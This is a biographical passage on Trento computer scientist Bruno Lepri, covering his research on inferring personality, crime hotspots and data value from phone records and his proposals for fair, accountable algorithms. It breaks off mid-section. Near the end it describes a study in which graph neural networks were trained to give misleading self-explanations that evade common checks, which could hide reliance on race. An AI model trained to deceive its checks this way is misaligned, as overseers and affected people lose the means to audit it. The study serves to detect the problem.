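# Bruno Lepri: Career and Research, from Computational Social Science to Human-Centric AI

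## Education, career and current roles

Bruno Lepri is an Italian computer scientist who leads the Mobile and Social Computing Lab (MobS) at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, northern Italy. He began by building software that infers people's personality and social behaviour from sensors and phone records. Later, mainly with the computer scientists Nuria Oliver and Alex Pentland, he wrote papers on making algorithmic decision-making fair, transparent and accountable. Algorithmic decision-making is any use of a model's output to make or support decisions about people, such as in lending, hiring or policing. His group now also runs experiments on how large language models behave towards one another and towards people. His work matters to debates about AI partly because he has both built systems that profile people, in research and in business, and proposed safeguards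 for such systems.

Lepri works in computational social science, which uses computer models and large digital datasets to study human behaviour and society. The data are records of what people do, such as their calls, locations, purchases and social media activity. In the conference talk *Understanding and rewiring cities and societies*, Lepri (2022) attributed the field's rise to the quantity of these records, now that phones, digital payments and wearable devices are widespread, and to advances in machine learning that turn the records into predictions. In another talk, *Understanding human behaviors*, he set conditions for this work: a renegotiation of who owns and manages personal data, tools that make algorithms more transparent and accountable, and living labs for trying out policies that rely on data. A living lab is a group of volunteers who test new technologies or policies in daily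 life while researchers observe.

FBK, where Lepri has spent most of his career, is a private foundation that the Autonomous Province of Trento established by law. According to the European Space Agency's profile *Fondazione Bruno Kessler*, it has operated since 2007 and continues the work of the Istituto Trentino di Cultura, which Bruno Kessler founded in 1962. The profile lists 410 researchers in 11 research centres.

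### Education and the years at MIT

Lepri took his degree in philosophy at the University of Bologna in 2005. His thesis, according to his 2024 curriculum vitae, was titled *Learning and Motivation: Design of an Intelligent Chess Tutoring System*. Also in 2005, he published a conference paper on motivational strategies for such a tutor, with Massimo Zancanaro among the co-authors. That November, he joined Zancanaro's group in Trento, which worked on intelligent interfaces, as a graduate student.

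He received his doctorate in information and communication technology from the University of Trento in 2009. His adviser was Fabio Pianesi, who remained a co-author for years. The thesis, *Multimodal Recognition of Personality Traits and Social Behaviors in Small Group Interaction*, was about what a computer can work out about people from the way they speak and move in a meeting ("multimodal" means the software combines several kinds of signal). Pentland, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-wrote an early paper in this line of work in 2007, so their collaboration began before Lepri's first stay in the United States.

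From May to December 2008, Lepri was a visiting student with the Changing Places group at MIT, where he worked under Stephen Intille and Kent Larson on software that recognises activities of daily living inside a home. He continued working on the same problem in Trento. As a junior researcher there from November 2008 to June 2010, he helped develop systems for Netcarity, a European project on ambient assisted living (technology that helps people, usually older people, manage at home).

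From June 2010 to June 2013, Lepri divided his time between FBK and Pentland's Human Dynamics group at the MIT Media Lab. A €180,000 Marie Curie fellowship, a European grant for researchers who work abroad, paid for this work. At MIT he worked on Friends and Family, a long experiment that used a community of graduate students' families as a living lab. The participants carried Android phones running Funf, software that collected data for studies of how people make decisions, how behaviour spreads between them and where the limits of their privacy lie.

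The other half of the fellowship produced a dataset at FBK, the SocioMetric Badges Corpus, which Lepri and his colleagues described in 2012. Lepri and Pianesi designed it with Pentland, Sigal Barsade and Tiziana Casciaro to study social behaviour inside complex organisations. The first of its three layers contains raw sensor data on voice features, infrared and Bluetooth signals, and body movement. The second describes the individuals, including their personality traits, and the third describes their social networks and the situations they were in. Training and testing a model that predicts personality from sensor data requires an independent measure of personality, which the second layer provides.

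In the second half of 2013 Lepri worked on the Mobile Territorial Lab at Trento Rise, another local research body. The project was a living lab of more than 100 families in Trento. Telecom Italia, Telefónica, FBK and the MIT Media Lab had launched it in November 2012, according to an older biography in FBK Magazine. Lepri remained an affiliate of Pentland's group until the end of 2014, helping to combine social media, phone and credit card data into maps of the "social health" of a city or a country. In January 2014 he also became head of his own group, MobS.

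### The laboratory in Trento

Lepri said in 2024 that the lab had between 15 and 20 members, from doctoral students to established researchers. They trained in computer science, physics, applied mathematics and social psychology. The lab's subject calls for this mix because a study of who meets whom in a city, for example, needs people who can process phone records, people who understand networks and people who can judge whether the result makes sense as a claim about human behavior.

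ELLIS Alicante's *Miniworkshop* (2025), on the group's visit to Oliver's institute in Spain, describes three lines of the group's research. One is computational social science, in which the lab models how people move, crime and unemployment in cities, and urban segregation. Another concerns graph neural networks, which learn from data made up of points and links, such as a record of contacts between people. The newest is cooperative AI, in which the lab builds and tests social agents that run on large language models. It also looks for ways to coordinate several AI agents, drawing on ideas from collective intelligence and from how people learn from each other.

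The lab is now part of FBK's Augmented Intelligence Center, although older biographies place it in the Digital Society centre. Alessandro Sperduti directs the Augmented Intelligence Center, which has nine research units. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Augmented Intelligence* describes the centre's purpose as combining the strengths of human and artificial intelligence and improving human decisions. This is close to Lepri's idea of human-centric AI, which preserves human autonomy, complements people's intelligence, behaves transparently and increases fairness.

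Much of the lab's money comes from large consortia in which it is one partner among many, so the projects' total budgets don't show how much the lab receives. TANGO, a European project on joint decision-making by people and machines, runs from October 2023 to September 2027 with a budget of about €8 million. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *TANGO* lists FBK's share as €463,750. The project's 21 partners plan to test their systems with pregnant women and new mothers, surgical teams, loan officers and applicants, and public policymakers, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Lepri's unit works on the models of "social" and cooperative AI meant to support those decisions. ELIAS, on AI for sustainability, runs from September 2023 to August 2027 with €11 million, and Nicu Sebe of the University of Trento coordinates it. In FAIR, an Italian programme with €114.5 million and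 about 350 researchers, Lepri co-leads the work on cooperative and hybrid human-machine intelligence with Andrea Passerini, also of Trento.

Lepri is also a senior researcher at FBK and co-directs two joint ventures with the University of Trento, according to FBK Magazine's *Bruno Lepri*, the institute's current biography, which includes news up to October 2026. One venture is a centre for computational social science, which involves the university's sociologists and economists. The other is the Trento unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. He is also Chief Scientific Officer of the AI company Ipazia and, since May 2024, a member of the scientific committee of Italy's National Tourism Observatory.

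### Pentland, Oliver and Data-Pop Alliance

Lepri's collaboration with Pentland began with shared experiments and grew into a partnership between FBK and MIT. In the summer of 2016 he returned to MIT as a visiting scientist to help launch the two institutions' joint initiative on what they called Human Dynamics Observatories. He organised its opening event, whose programme included academics such as the economist Susan Athey and people from Vodafone, Barclays and the World Bank. The guest list reflects the field's dependence on phone companies and banks, which hold most of the data and which researchers have to persuade to share it.

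Oliver wrote her doctorate at the MIT Media Lab under Pentland, then worked at Microsoft for seven years and was scientific director at the phone company Telefónica for almost nine, according to Data-Pop Alliance (2016), which appointed her its first Chief Data Scientist. Telefónica was a partner in the Mobile Territorial Lab, and the earliest joint papers in Lepri's publication list date from 2014, when she still worked there. She later chaired the working group on transparency for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI models and represented Spain on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, according to Fundación Banco Sabadell's *CV* (2025).

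Lepri and Oliver have long-standing ties through the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). Oliver co-founded the network, is its vice-president and directs its institute in Alicante. Lepri has been a fellow of its programme on human-centric machine learning, which Oliver co-directs, since 2019. In 2022 he joined the Alicante institute's scientific advisory board, of which Pentland is also a member. He and Sebe run the ELLIS unit in Trento, which started in September 2023. ELLIS Alicante's page about Lepri also describes him as an associate scientist and lists 13 joint publications from 2020 to 2025. The earliest cover the use of phone data against COVID-19, later ones cover the ethics of AI, and the most recent cover a bias, found in both people and AI models, towards attributing other good qualities to people with attractive faces.

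Data-Pop Alliance is a non-profit organisation that applies data science to poverty, crime, migration and other development problems. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, MIT and the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, created it in 2013. Several of Lepri's biographies also list the Flowminder Foundation as a founder, but *Emmanuel Letouzé*, the United Nations System Staff College's profile of the alliance's director, dates Flowminder's entry to 2016. In their launch post, the founders wrote that big data "must increase and not reduce the power of citizens". They objected that the people who generate the data gain less from it than the companies and governments that watch them. Lepri starts from much the same complaint in his own papers on personal data.

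He worked with the alliance from January 2015. One of his projects there was a tool for diagnosing the causes of crime in cities, by district and over time. Another aimed to find ways to measure the UN development indicators that had no agreed method. In the 2018 Data for Refugees challenge, Türk Telekom opened anonymised call records to research groups that proposed ways to improve the lives of Syrian refugees in Turkey, for example in health, schooling or work. Lepri helped organise the challenge and co-edited the resulting book.

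Biographies give different titles for his role at the alliance. Politecnico di Torino listed him as a "senior research affiliate" in 2018, and Internet Festival's *Bruno Lepri* (2020) lists him as Head of Research. His own CV lists him as senior scientific advisor and member of the leadership team. Some pages still present the connection as current, but FBK's biography, the most recent, describes it as past.

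### Company posts

Lepri co-founded his first company, Profilio, in February 2017 and became its Chief Innovation Officer. It sells psychometric profiling, in which software estimates people's psychological traits for use in advertising and personnel work. Lepri lists Samsung, the fitness company Technogym and the insurer HDI among its clients. The business grew out of his research. In 2017 he also co-authored a paper on what Facebook profile pictures reveal about personality and a proposal for using Profilio's profiles to make social media advertising more effective.

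From August 2019 to May 2022 he was Chief AI Scientist at ManpowerGroup, the multinational staffing company. He helped to design its AI strategy and sat on the committee that reviewed new AI projects, chaired by the company's general counsel. He also directed a team of four or five engineers and data scientists who worked on a system that recommends ways to close skills gaps in the French labour market, and on a model of employability from non-verbal behaviour in job interviews. The second project applied the subject of his doctorate, what people's behaviour reveals about them, to a setting where the result can affect whether someone gets a job. Lepri has worked on the supplier's side in both hiring and targeted advertising, which are standard cases in the dispute over algorithmic decisions.

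Lepri joined Ipazia in July 2022, and he hires and leads its applied scientists. The company builds AI systems for banks, energy companies and recruiters, as well as algorithms that spot risky behaviour among gamblers. *Hypatia, Alverà's start-up beats AI bigwigs*, an article by Condina in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, described a company of 18 people in Milan, founded in 2021 by the former Goldman Sachs banker Giorgio Alverà. Ipazia adds a layer of AI agents to existing large models rather than training its own. The agents split an office task, such as finding and ordering an item from a catalogue, into smaller steps for the model to carry out. On one level of WorkArena++, a test of such tasks, the company reported a score of 90.3%, against 86.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 79.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The margin is better evidence for the added layer's value on this kind of routine work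 than for any advance in the underlying models, and stronger models have since come out.

Lepri has also held smaller advisory roles. He sat on the big data committee of ISTAT, Italy's statistics office, from 2016 to 2020 and on a government task force on the data economy in 2022. He has consulted for the World Bank on big data and for Microsoft and LinkedIn on the effect of AI on jobs.

### Awards

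Most of Lepri's prizes are for work on phones, personality and personal data. *Money Walks*, a study with Oliver and others of the price people put on their phone data, won a best paper award in 2014 at UbiComp, a leading conference on computing in everyday settings. A paper on the role of personality in social networks and behaviour change won the James Chen Annual Award in 2016 as the best article in the journal *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction*. In 2021 the Mobile and Ubiquitous Multimedia conference gave its ten-year impact award to a 2011 paper in which Wen Dong, Lepri and Pentland used phone data to model how friendships and habits shape each other. An entry on predicting crime from footfall won first prize at a London datathon, a data analysis contest, in 2013.

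## Inferring personality, crime and the value of data from behaviour

Most of Lepri's studies of behaviour follow the same procedure. The researchers start with raw records, such as phone calls or recordings of a meeting, and compute features, numbers that each summarise one aspect of the behaviour. They train a model on cases where they already know the answer, such as people who have filled in a personality questionnaire, and then use it to predict the answer for new cases. Finally, they compare its score with a baseline, often the score of a model that always gives the most common answer. If the model beats the baseline, the records contain information about the answer, but this doesn't establish cause and effect. For example, phone data can help identify districts with a lot of crime without showing how to reduce it.

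The main studies date from 2012 to 2021. Machine learning has advanced a long way since then, so their accuracy figures are now history.

### Personality from meetings and phone contacts

Psychologists often describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. *Connecting Meeting Behavior with Extraversion* (2012), which Lepri wrote with Pianesi, Sebe and others, continued the subject of his doctorate. Speaking time and social attention (who looks at whom) both helped a classifier recognise extraverts, and its accuracy depended on how long they were observed. The attention a person received from others was not enough on its own. However, a meeting is a narrow sample of anyone's behaviour, and how much people talk also depends on the task and their rank.

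Phones supply a longer record of behaviour, which Staiano, Lepri and colleagues (2012) used in *Friends don't Lie* to reconstruct people's social networks and predict their Big Five traits from the shape of those networks. They described each participant's "ego-network", which consists of the person, their contacts and the links among those contacts, with standard measures. Transitivity, for example, reflects how often a person's contacts are also in touch with each other. Four contacts have six possible links among them, so if three of those links exist, half of the possible triangles that include the person are closed. Other measures capture how central the person is, or how many of their contacts lead to people they could not otherwise reach.

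The study compared phone networks with networks drawn from surveys, in which people name their own contacts, and the phone networks predicted personality better. According to the summary in *Personality Traits and Ego-network Dynamics* (2017), extraverts tended to keep their close contacts together, partly by introducing them to each other. The same article cites a Facebook study by Friggeri and colleagues, which similarly found that the more extraverted people were, the less their friends split into separate communities. This pattern could arise because extraverts introduce their friends to each other or because belonging to a close-knit group makes people more outgoing, and a classifier works equally well in either case.

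*The role of personality in shaping social networks and mediating behavioral change* (2016), by Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, validated the approach on data from Friends and Family, the experiment with graduate students' families at MIT. One campus community is a poor basis for claims about people in general. The "correct" answers in this research also came from questionnaires, so even a perfect model would predict how people describe themselves, which may differ from how they are. When a company uses the method for hiring or advertising, as in Lepri's work at Profilio and ManpowerGroup, a wrong prediction has consequences for an identifiable person.

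### What people charge for their phone data

The researchers used the Mobile Territorial Lab, the living lab of more than 100 Trento families, to study how people feel about handing over such records. Lepri helped to define its three lines of research: automatic analysis of behaviour, new ways to manage personal data, and the use of peer pressure to promote cooperation and trust. The lab recruited young families with children, and existing members brought in people they knew. Volunteers carried a phone that logged their calls, location, app use and photo-taking, and in return received a monthly credit for calls, texts and data. They kept full rights over their data and could have it deleted.

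For *Money Walks* (2014), Staiano, Oliver and colleagues ran a six-week auction there in late 2013 with 60 of the volunteers, who were 28 to 44 years old. Each night a program turned the previous day's records into a personal survey, and at noon each participant got a text message as a reminder to fill it in. The survey listed up to four items the participant could sell, one each about location, calls, apps and photos. The photos themselves were not for sale. An item could be a single event ("Yesterday, at 14:23, you shot one picture"), a derived figure such as the distance travelled, or a count such as the number of places visited. For each item, the participant could name a price or refuse to sell.

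The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid. If three people asked for €1, €2 and €5, the first would sell the item and receive €2. In theory, sellers do best by asking for exactly what the item is worth to them. Asking for more cannot raise the payment, because someone else's bid sets it, but it can lose them a worthwhile sale. Asking for less can only add sales that pay less than the item is worth to them. The winner handed the information over to the living lab, which could use it however it liked.

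In the first three weeks, the researchers held 36 auctions, each covering a week of bids. They then held 560 daily auctions in smaller groups, which gave people more chances to win. Participants learned the results by email every Thursday. In all, 29 people won at least once, and the lab paid out €262 in Amazon vouchers. At the end, participants put a price on everything the lab had collected about them in each category.

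| Type of data | Median daily bid | Median price for six weeks' data | Mean price for six weeks' data | Average share of daily items refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | €3 | €22.50 | €588.10 | 17.7% |
| Calls | €2 | €15 | €51.10 | 5.0% |
| Apps | €2 | €20 | €170.40 | 7.6% |
| Photos (number and time) | €1 | €5 | €25.10 | 9.3% |

Location was the most expensive category and the one people most often refused to sell. In the daily auctions, participants explained a quarter of their highest location bids as attempts to avoid selling. When they priced all six weeks together, a few very high demands pulled the averages far above the medians. These prices may also reflect how the researchers presented the data, since participants saw their movements on a map before naming a figure. Staiano and colleagues concluded that a buyer does better to collect single items cheaply and combine them,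 while a seller does better to sell in bulk.

The bids are weaker evidence of what data is "worth" than the auction's design suggests. If people had simply reported a fixed value, their bids should not have changed when auctions became more frequent, but they fell in all four categories. Participants also said that they had made 61% of their lowest bids for call data to win. Bids varied with context too, rising on a public holiday and on a day when strong winds caused accidents and blocked roads. An earlier Spanish study by Carrascal and colleagues found a median of €7 for web-browsing data, against €2 overall in Trento. The Spanish participants answered questions while they were browsing, whereas those in Trento answered about the day before.

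The researchers also looked for traits that went with higher prices. People who travelled further each day asked more for their location data, with a correlation of 0.29, while heavy app users asked less for data about apps. Staiano and colleagues concluded that prices were related to behaviour but not to socio-demographic characteristics, although they also found a correlation of 0.32 between personal income and the price of six weeks' location data. With 60 people and many pairs of variables, some of these correlations could be due to chance. The sample is also unusual because everyone in it had already agreed to let researchers track their phone.

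The answers on trust were much clearer. When asked who should look after their data, nearly all participants put themselves first, far ahead of banks, phone companies, the government and insurers. The finding supports the idea of personal data stores, which Lepri and his co-authors took up in their policy proposals.

### Crime in London

Lepri's crime research makes predictions about places. It follows the criminologist David Weisburd's 2008 proposal that police should focus on where crime happens rather than on profiles of offenders. The first study grew out of the 2013 London datathon. In *Once Upon a Crime* (2014), Bogomolov, Lepri and colleagues tried to predict which parts of the city would have a lot of crime the following month.

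Telefónica had divided London into 124,119 cells and estimated the number of people in each one for every hour of three weeks, from the calls passing through its phone masts and its share of the local market. It also estimated their sex, their age group and whether they lived there, worked there or were visiting. No individual's movements appeared in the data. The researchers computed averages, extremes and spreads for each of these figures, as well as the Shannon entropy, a measure of variety:

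H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people in group i. H is zero when everyone in a cell belongs to the same age group and highest when all age groups are equally common. The researchers repeated the calculations over several time windows, which gave about 6,000 features, and kept 68 of them. They trained a random forest, which takes the most common prediction from many decision trees, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

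A model that always predicted "high crime" would have been right 53.15% of the time. The random forest's accuracy was 62.18% with official statistics on matters such as employment, housing and migration, 68.37% with phone data, and 69.54% with both. So the official statistics added little to the phone data, which are also much more up to date. Of the 20 most useful features, none came from the official statistics, and 11 described how many people were at home and how that number varied.

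An accuracy of almost 70% still means the model got about three in every ten cells wrong, and the task was easier than the word "hotspot" implies. The researchers counted a cell as a hotspot if it had more than the median of five recorded crimes in January 2013. More than half of the cells qualified, and one with six crimes received the same label as one with 289. The phone data covered only three weeks around Christmas, and the last few days fell in the same month as the crimes. The researchers split the cells at random, so test cells could have close neighbours in the training data, and the result is therefore little evidence of how the model would do in another city.

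The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a model that predicts crime from last month's crimes alone. Bogomolov and colleagues argued that such models cannot deal with areas that have no crime history, whereas theirs could flag an area because it resembles known trouble spots. They added that this would help where people report less crime. But their model was also trained on reported crimes, so gaps in reporting affect which areas it classifies as safe. It makes no predictions about individuals, but more patrols in a flagged area would affect everyone who lives there, a standard objection to predictive policing.

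Lepri, Pentland and their colleagues continued this work in *Moves on the street* (2015), published in the journal *Big Data*. The paper again classified hotspots from aggregated, anonymised data on people's movements. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025), in which Lepri was not involved, cites the 2015 paper and examines what mobility data add to forecasts for small areas and short periods in four US cities.

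### Different cities, different patterns

Lepri next asked whether the conditions that go with crime are the same everywhere. He had practical reasons to ask, as in 2018 the Inter-American Development Bank gave $60,000 to his project on modernising crime data analysis. De Nadai, Xu and colleagues (2020), with Lepri as last author, compared Bogotá, Boston, Los Angeles and Chicago in *Socio-economic, built environment, and mobility conditions associated with crime*. They counted a year of serious crimes in areas of about 0.38 square kilometres, excluding most thefts without force, such as shoplifting and pickpocketing.

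For each small area, the researchers recorded the population, shops, restaurants and nightlife. They then described the neighbourhood within half a mile in three ways. Social conditions included poverty, unemployment, resident turnover and ethnic diversity. The built environment included block size, the mix of land uses and the age of buildings. Mobility covered how many people stop in an area and how many visit for reasons other than home or work. The researchers simulated mobility from the call records of millions of people, but had no phone data for Chicago.

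The model has the form ln E(Y) = Xβ + b, where Y is the number of crimes in an area, X holds the area's features, and the coefficients β weight those features. Neighbouring areas tend to have similar crime levels for reasons the features miss, and the term b captures this. Including b allowed the researchers to separate the variation the features explain from the variation only location explains.

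| City | Explained by the area's own features | Explained by all features | All features plus spatial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 54% | 70% | 80% |
| Boston | 21% | 70% | 75% |
| Los Angeles | 18% | 56% | 74% |
| Chicago (no mobility data) | 9% | 67% | 79% |

Adding data about the neighbourhood made a very large difference in the three US cities and a smaller one in Bogotá. In Bogotá, however, a version without the neighbourhood's built environment predicted crime slightly better than the combined model in areas left out of the training data. The combined model also overestimated crime in part of Engativá, a densely populated district of the city, because it gave so much weight to the number of people present.

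The coefficients differed between cities, and some changed sign. A greater mix of land uses was associated with less crime in Bogotá and Los Angeles but more in Boston. Buildings of varied age were associated with less crime in Boston and Los Angeles but more in Bogotá. In every city studied, areas with more shops, restaurants and people had more crime, as did neighbourhoods that attracted many visitors. This goes against the urbanist Jane Jacobs's argument that busy streets are safe, but the model counts crimes per area, so a busy street can have more robberies than an empty one and still be safer for each person on it.

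De Nadai and colleagues then built a model using only the features whose association with crime had the same direction in every city, but it performed worse than the full model. In FBK's *Crime in large cities*, De Nadai said that there was "not (yet)" a model suitable for every city. FBK also said the findings made it very difficult to make universal recommendations for reducing crime. A city that copied another's policy because of these correlations could be relying on a pattern that is reversed locally.

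Even within one city, the coefficients do not estimate what a policy would achieve. Several features are correlated, so their separate weights are hard to estimate, and the model ignores changes over the day. Its crime figures come from police records, which miss unreported crimes and may reflect how officers work. The call data range from 2010 in Boston to 2014 in Bogotá. The article presents its correlations as leads for later experiments and causal studies.

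By 2026, Lepri was making this argument about the whole field. *Computational approaches and the future of urban crime research*, published in *Nature* that year, analyses the growth of computational methods in the research literature. Its first author is Gian Maria Campedelli, a criminologist at the University of Trento and FBK, and FBK's *Safer cities with AI and algorithms* (2026) names Lepri as a co-author. Campedelli and Lepri had earlier reviewed the subject in *Crime, inequality and public health*, which describes how physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists moved into crime research over two decades.

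According to FBK, the *Nature* article calls for researchers to use AI to test causal explanations as well as to make forecasts. Lepri said that AI must do more than guess where the next crime will happen and should help people understand its root causes. His London study did not meet this standard. To find out whether better street lighting prevents robberies, for example, a city would have to compare similar streets with and without new lights, ideally choosing at random which streets get them. Campedelli warned that companies collect much of the new data for commercial purposes, so it may misrepresent the communities under study. He also said that policies are hard to evaluate in Italy because it trails many Western countries in the availability of data. The article documents growth in research, which does not show that policies designed with these methods have made any city safer.

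### Contact tracing in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Lepri's group used behavioural data to simulate the effect of apps that warn people who have been near an infected person. *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control* (Cencetti, Santin and colleagues, 2021) drew mainly on a month of contacts among 706 university students, whose phones detected each other by Bluetooth. Signal strength gave a rough estimate of distance. The researchers simulated an infection spreading through these contacts, isolated cases after a two-day delay and tested five definitions of a risky contact.

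The results depended on the reproductive number, the average number of people each infected person infects. At 2, practically no definition stopped the epidemic, even if 60% of people used the app. At 1.5, with 40% using it and health services finding 80% of cases, four of the five definitions worked, but one more day of delay made all five fail. At 1.2, all five worked with only 20% using the app, as long as health services found at least half of the cases. In October 2020, about 20% of people in Italy and 32% in the United Kingdom used an app, so it could help only where masks and distancing had already slowed the virus.

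Broader definitions of a contact caught more infections but sent more healthy people into quarantine. The best compromise was to count contacts longer than 15 to 20 minutes within about two to three metres. Unlike the crime models, this simulation estimates the effect of an intervention, but its estimate depends on assumptions about how infection varies with distance and time, and on the contacts of one group of students.

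Later studies looked at contact-tracing apps in use. In Norway, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, analysed contacts among 12.5% of the adult population. They put the app's technical tracing efficacy at 80% and estimated that manual tracing would have missed at least 11% of the close contacts the app found. In Belgium, however, Geenen, Raymenants and colleagues (2023), in *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium*, reported major bottlenecks.

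## Proposals for fair, transparent and accountable algorithms

In three papers published between 2016 and 2021, Lepri and his co-authors asked what conditions should apply when people act on algorithms' predictions, such as those about crime or personality. They argued that algorithms could make better decisions than people, who are often prejudiced, tired or corrupt. But this would require protecting people's privacy, letting outsiders understand and challenge the results, and preventing discrimination.

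*The Tyranny of Data* (Lepri, Staiano et al., 2016) adapts its title from the economist William Easterly's phrase "tyranny of experts", which he used to criticise development aid. His cases included a World Bank project in Uganda in which soldiers drove farmers from their homes so that a British company could plant trees. Lepri and his co-authors feared that officials could similarly use data to justify bad policies, because a decision would look objective while the people affected could neither see how it was made nor hold anyone responsible. They set three requirements, which Lepri also presented in his talk on understanding human behaviour: personal control of data, accountable algorithms and living labs.

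*Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Algorithmic Decision-making Processes* (Lepri, Oliver and colleagues, 2018) set privacy aside and concentrated on discrimination and opacity. Its main addition was a review of competing mathematical definitions of fairness. *Ethical Machines* (Lepri, Oliver and Pentland, 2021) brought privacy back and presented the whole programme as human-centric AI. It replaced living labs with fairness in the list of requirements, but still called for real-world tests. It also stated that the programme's aim was not to increase the use of AI by making people trust it more.

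The claim that algorithms can improve on human judgement needs checking in each case. The 2021 article cites an experiment in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as children's school grades and families' evictions. The best machine-learning models did only slightly better than simple baselines. But the article also cites an argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, because designers have to specify what a model should predict and from which data, whereas a manager's motives are hard to examine.

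### Privacy and control over data

Removing names from phone records does not make them anonymous. The 2016 and 2021 papers cite work by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues on a dataset of 1.5 million phone users. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in it. In the card records of a million shoppers, four points were enough for 90%. An attacker must first learn the four points from another source, for example by knowing where a colleague was at four times last month. The attacker can then look for the one record that fits and read the rest of the colleague's movements.

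Models can also infer things that people have never disclosed. The 2021 article describes a study in which Facebook "likes" were enough to distinguish Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. Control over one's own records only partly protects against this, since a company can train its model on other people's data and apply it to the little it knows about a new customer.

Lepri and colleagues described several technical protections. Differential privacy adds noise to results so that they reveal very little about whether any one person's record is in the data. In its standard form, the guarantee is:

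P(result with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your record)

The same limit applies when the two sides are swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually less accurate results. In federated learning, organisations train a shared model by exchanging only its parameters, not their raw data. The parameters can still contain traces of the data, so the authors recommended combining federated learning with differential privacy.

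Other proposals change who controls the data. In a personal data store, people keep their own records and decide who may use them. Young families in the Mobile Territorial Lab tried one called MyDataStore, which let them share anonymised information with each other, such as how they spent their money. Thomas Hardjono and Pentland proposed data cooperatives, which extend this control to a group. Members own their data and can withdraw it. They also own the cooperative, which has a legal duty to act in their interest. Data cooperatives are modelled on credit unions and are meant to give members the bargaining power that an individual lacks when dealing with a large company.

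Open Algorithms (OPAL), which Data-Pop Alliance helped to found, takes a different approach that its founders call "sending the code to the data". Suppose a statistics office wants to know how many people travel between two districts. The office sends a query to a phone company's servers instead of asking for the call records. The query uses an algorithm that experts, officials or community representatives have already checked for bias and other side effects. The company can refuse the query or remove detail from the answer, and its software can check for a series of queries that would together expose someone. A log of queries and answers allows a later audit.

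Data stores and cooperatives give people control over the data they produce, whereas OPAL leaves the data with the company. Lepri and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that OPAL does not address how companies use data internally or correct bias in the data.

OPAL has developed more slowly than its founders planned. It began with pilots in Senegal and Colombia. SDSN, a research network set up under the United Nations, expected these to end in mid-2018, and the founders hoped to reach two more countries by the end of that year. In September 2019, the project received $250,000 to move "beyond testing and piloting" in Senegal and Colombia, according to the Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *King Baudouin Foundation*.

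In early 2020 the founders asked Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses phone data, to lead the work with phone companies. Flowminder built on the idea with its own software and worked with the operator Digicel in Haiti. It planned to offer some historical data for free and charge for recent estimates, to make the service less dependent on donors. The founders became advisers. A later grant record, the Hewlett Foundation's *Flowminder Foundation*, describes OPAL as a project in Senegal and Haiti. Data-Pop Alliance also received $130,000 from the World Food Programme for a version that would help Senegal respond to floods, due to launch at the end of 2024. Funders remained interested, but the grants are not evidence that OPAL has improved any government's decisions.

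### Opacity and explanations

All three papers use the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its decisions.

| Kind of opacity | Cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | The owner keeps the system secret, to protect a business or stop people from gaming it | Laws that favour open-source systems |
| Illiterate | Most people lack the technical skills to understand it | Education, and independent experts who advise those affected |
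| Intrinsic | The model is too complex to interpret | Simpler models, or explanations of complex ones |

Publishing the code is not always possible or enough. Fraudsters could study a published fraud detector to evade it, and some systems change after every decision. The 2018 paper therefore describes methods by Joshua Kroll and colleagues for holding a decision-maker to account while the rule stays secret. A bank could deposit a sealed digital copy of its lending rule before it considers any applications. Later it could prove mathematically that it had applied this rule to everyone, without revealing it. This would prevent the bank from making up a different rule for an applicant it disliked, but it would not ensure that the original rule was fair.

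The simplest remedy for intrinsic opacity is a model that a person can read, such as a short decision tree. Lepri and his co-authors warned that such models may be less accurate, and the later papers discussed explanations of complex models at greater length. One technique, LIME, explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour in similar cases. If a bank explains that it refused a loan because of low income, an applicant whose income it recorded wrongly knows what to contest. This only works if the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision.

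Lepri's group has since found that explanations can fail this condition completely. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026), which Lepri co-authored, studies graph neural networks designed to explain their own predictions. In these models, an extractor selects the part of the graph that supposedly matters, and a classifier makes the prediction from that selection alone, so the selection should also serve as the explanation.

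In the researchers' example, each graph contains red and blue points, and the task is to say whether there are more blue ones. Every graph also contains one green point and one violet point, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor can count the red and blue points, then select the violet point if there are more blue ones and the green point otherwise. The classifier only has to learn which answer each colour stands for. The model is always right, but its explanation is a point that every graph contains, regardless of the answer.

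Azzolin and colleagues then trained three types of model on four datasets to give misleading explanations. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the explanations closely matched the ones the researchers had chosen, and accuracy was never more than about two percentage points below that of normally trained models. A company could use the same method to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race. This requires control over the training, which a company has when it builds its own model.

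Common checks often missed the deception. In one case, an existing check rejected none of the misleading explanations, while the researchers' new test rejected 48%. The new test keeps the highlighted part of the graph and removes many combinations of the rest. If the highlighted part is enough for the prediction, the prediction should not change.

The fault also appeared without manipulation. One model recognised handwritten digits with 86.8% accuracy while highlighting background pixels, and the new test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another model highlighted the digits, and the test rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. The test can wrongly reject sound explanations, and it fails to reject those that mix relevant and irrelevant parts. The experiments cover only graph networks, and their results do not apply to models simple enough for a person to read in full. But they show that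 a convincing explanation, even from a model designed to provide one, needs an independent check before anyone relies on it as a safeguard.

### Competing definitions of fairness

Leaving race out of the data often fails to prevent racial discrimination because other information can stand in for race. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode can reveal an applicant's probable race.

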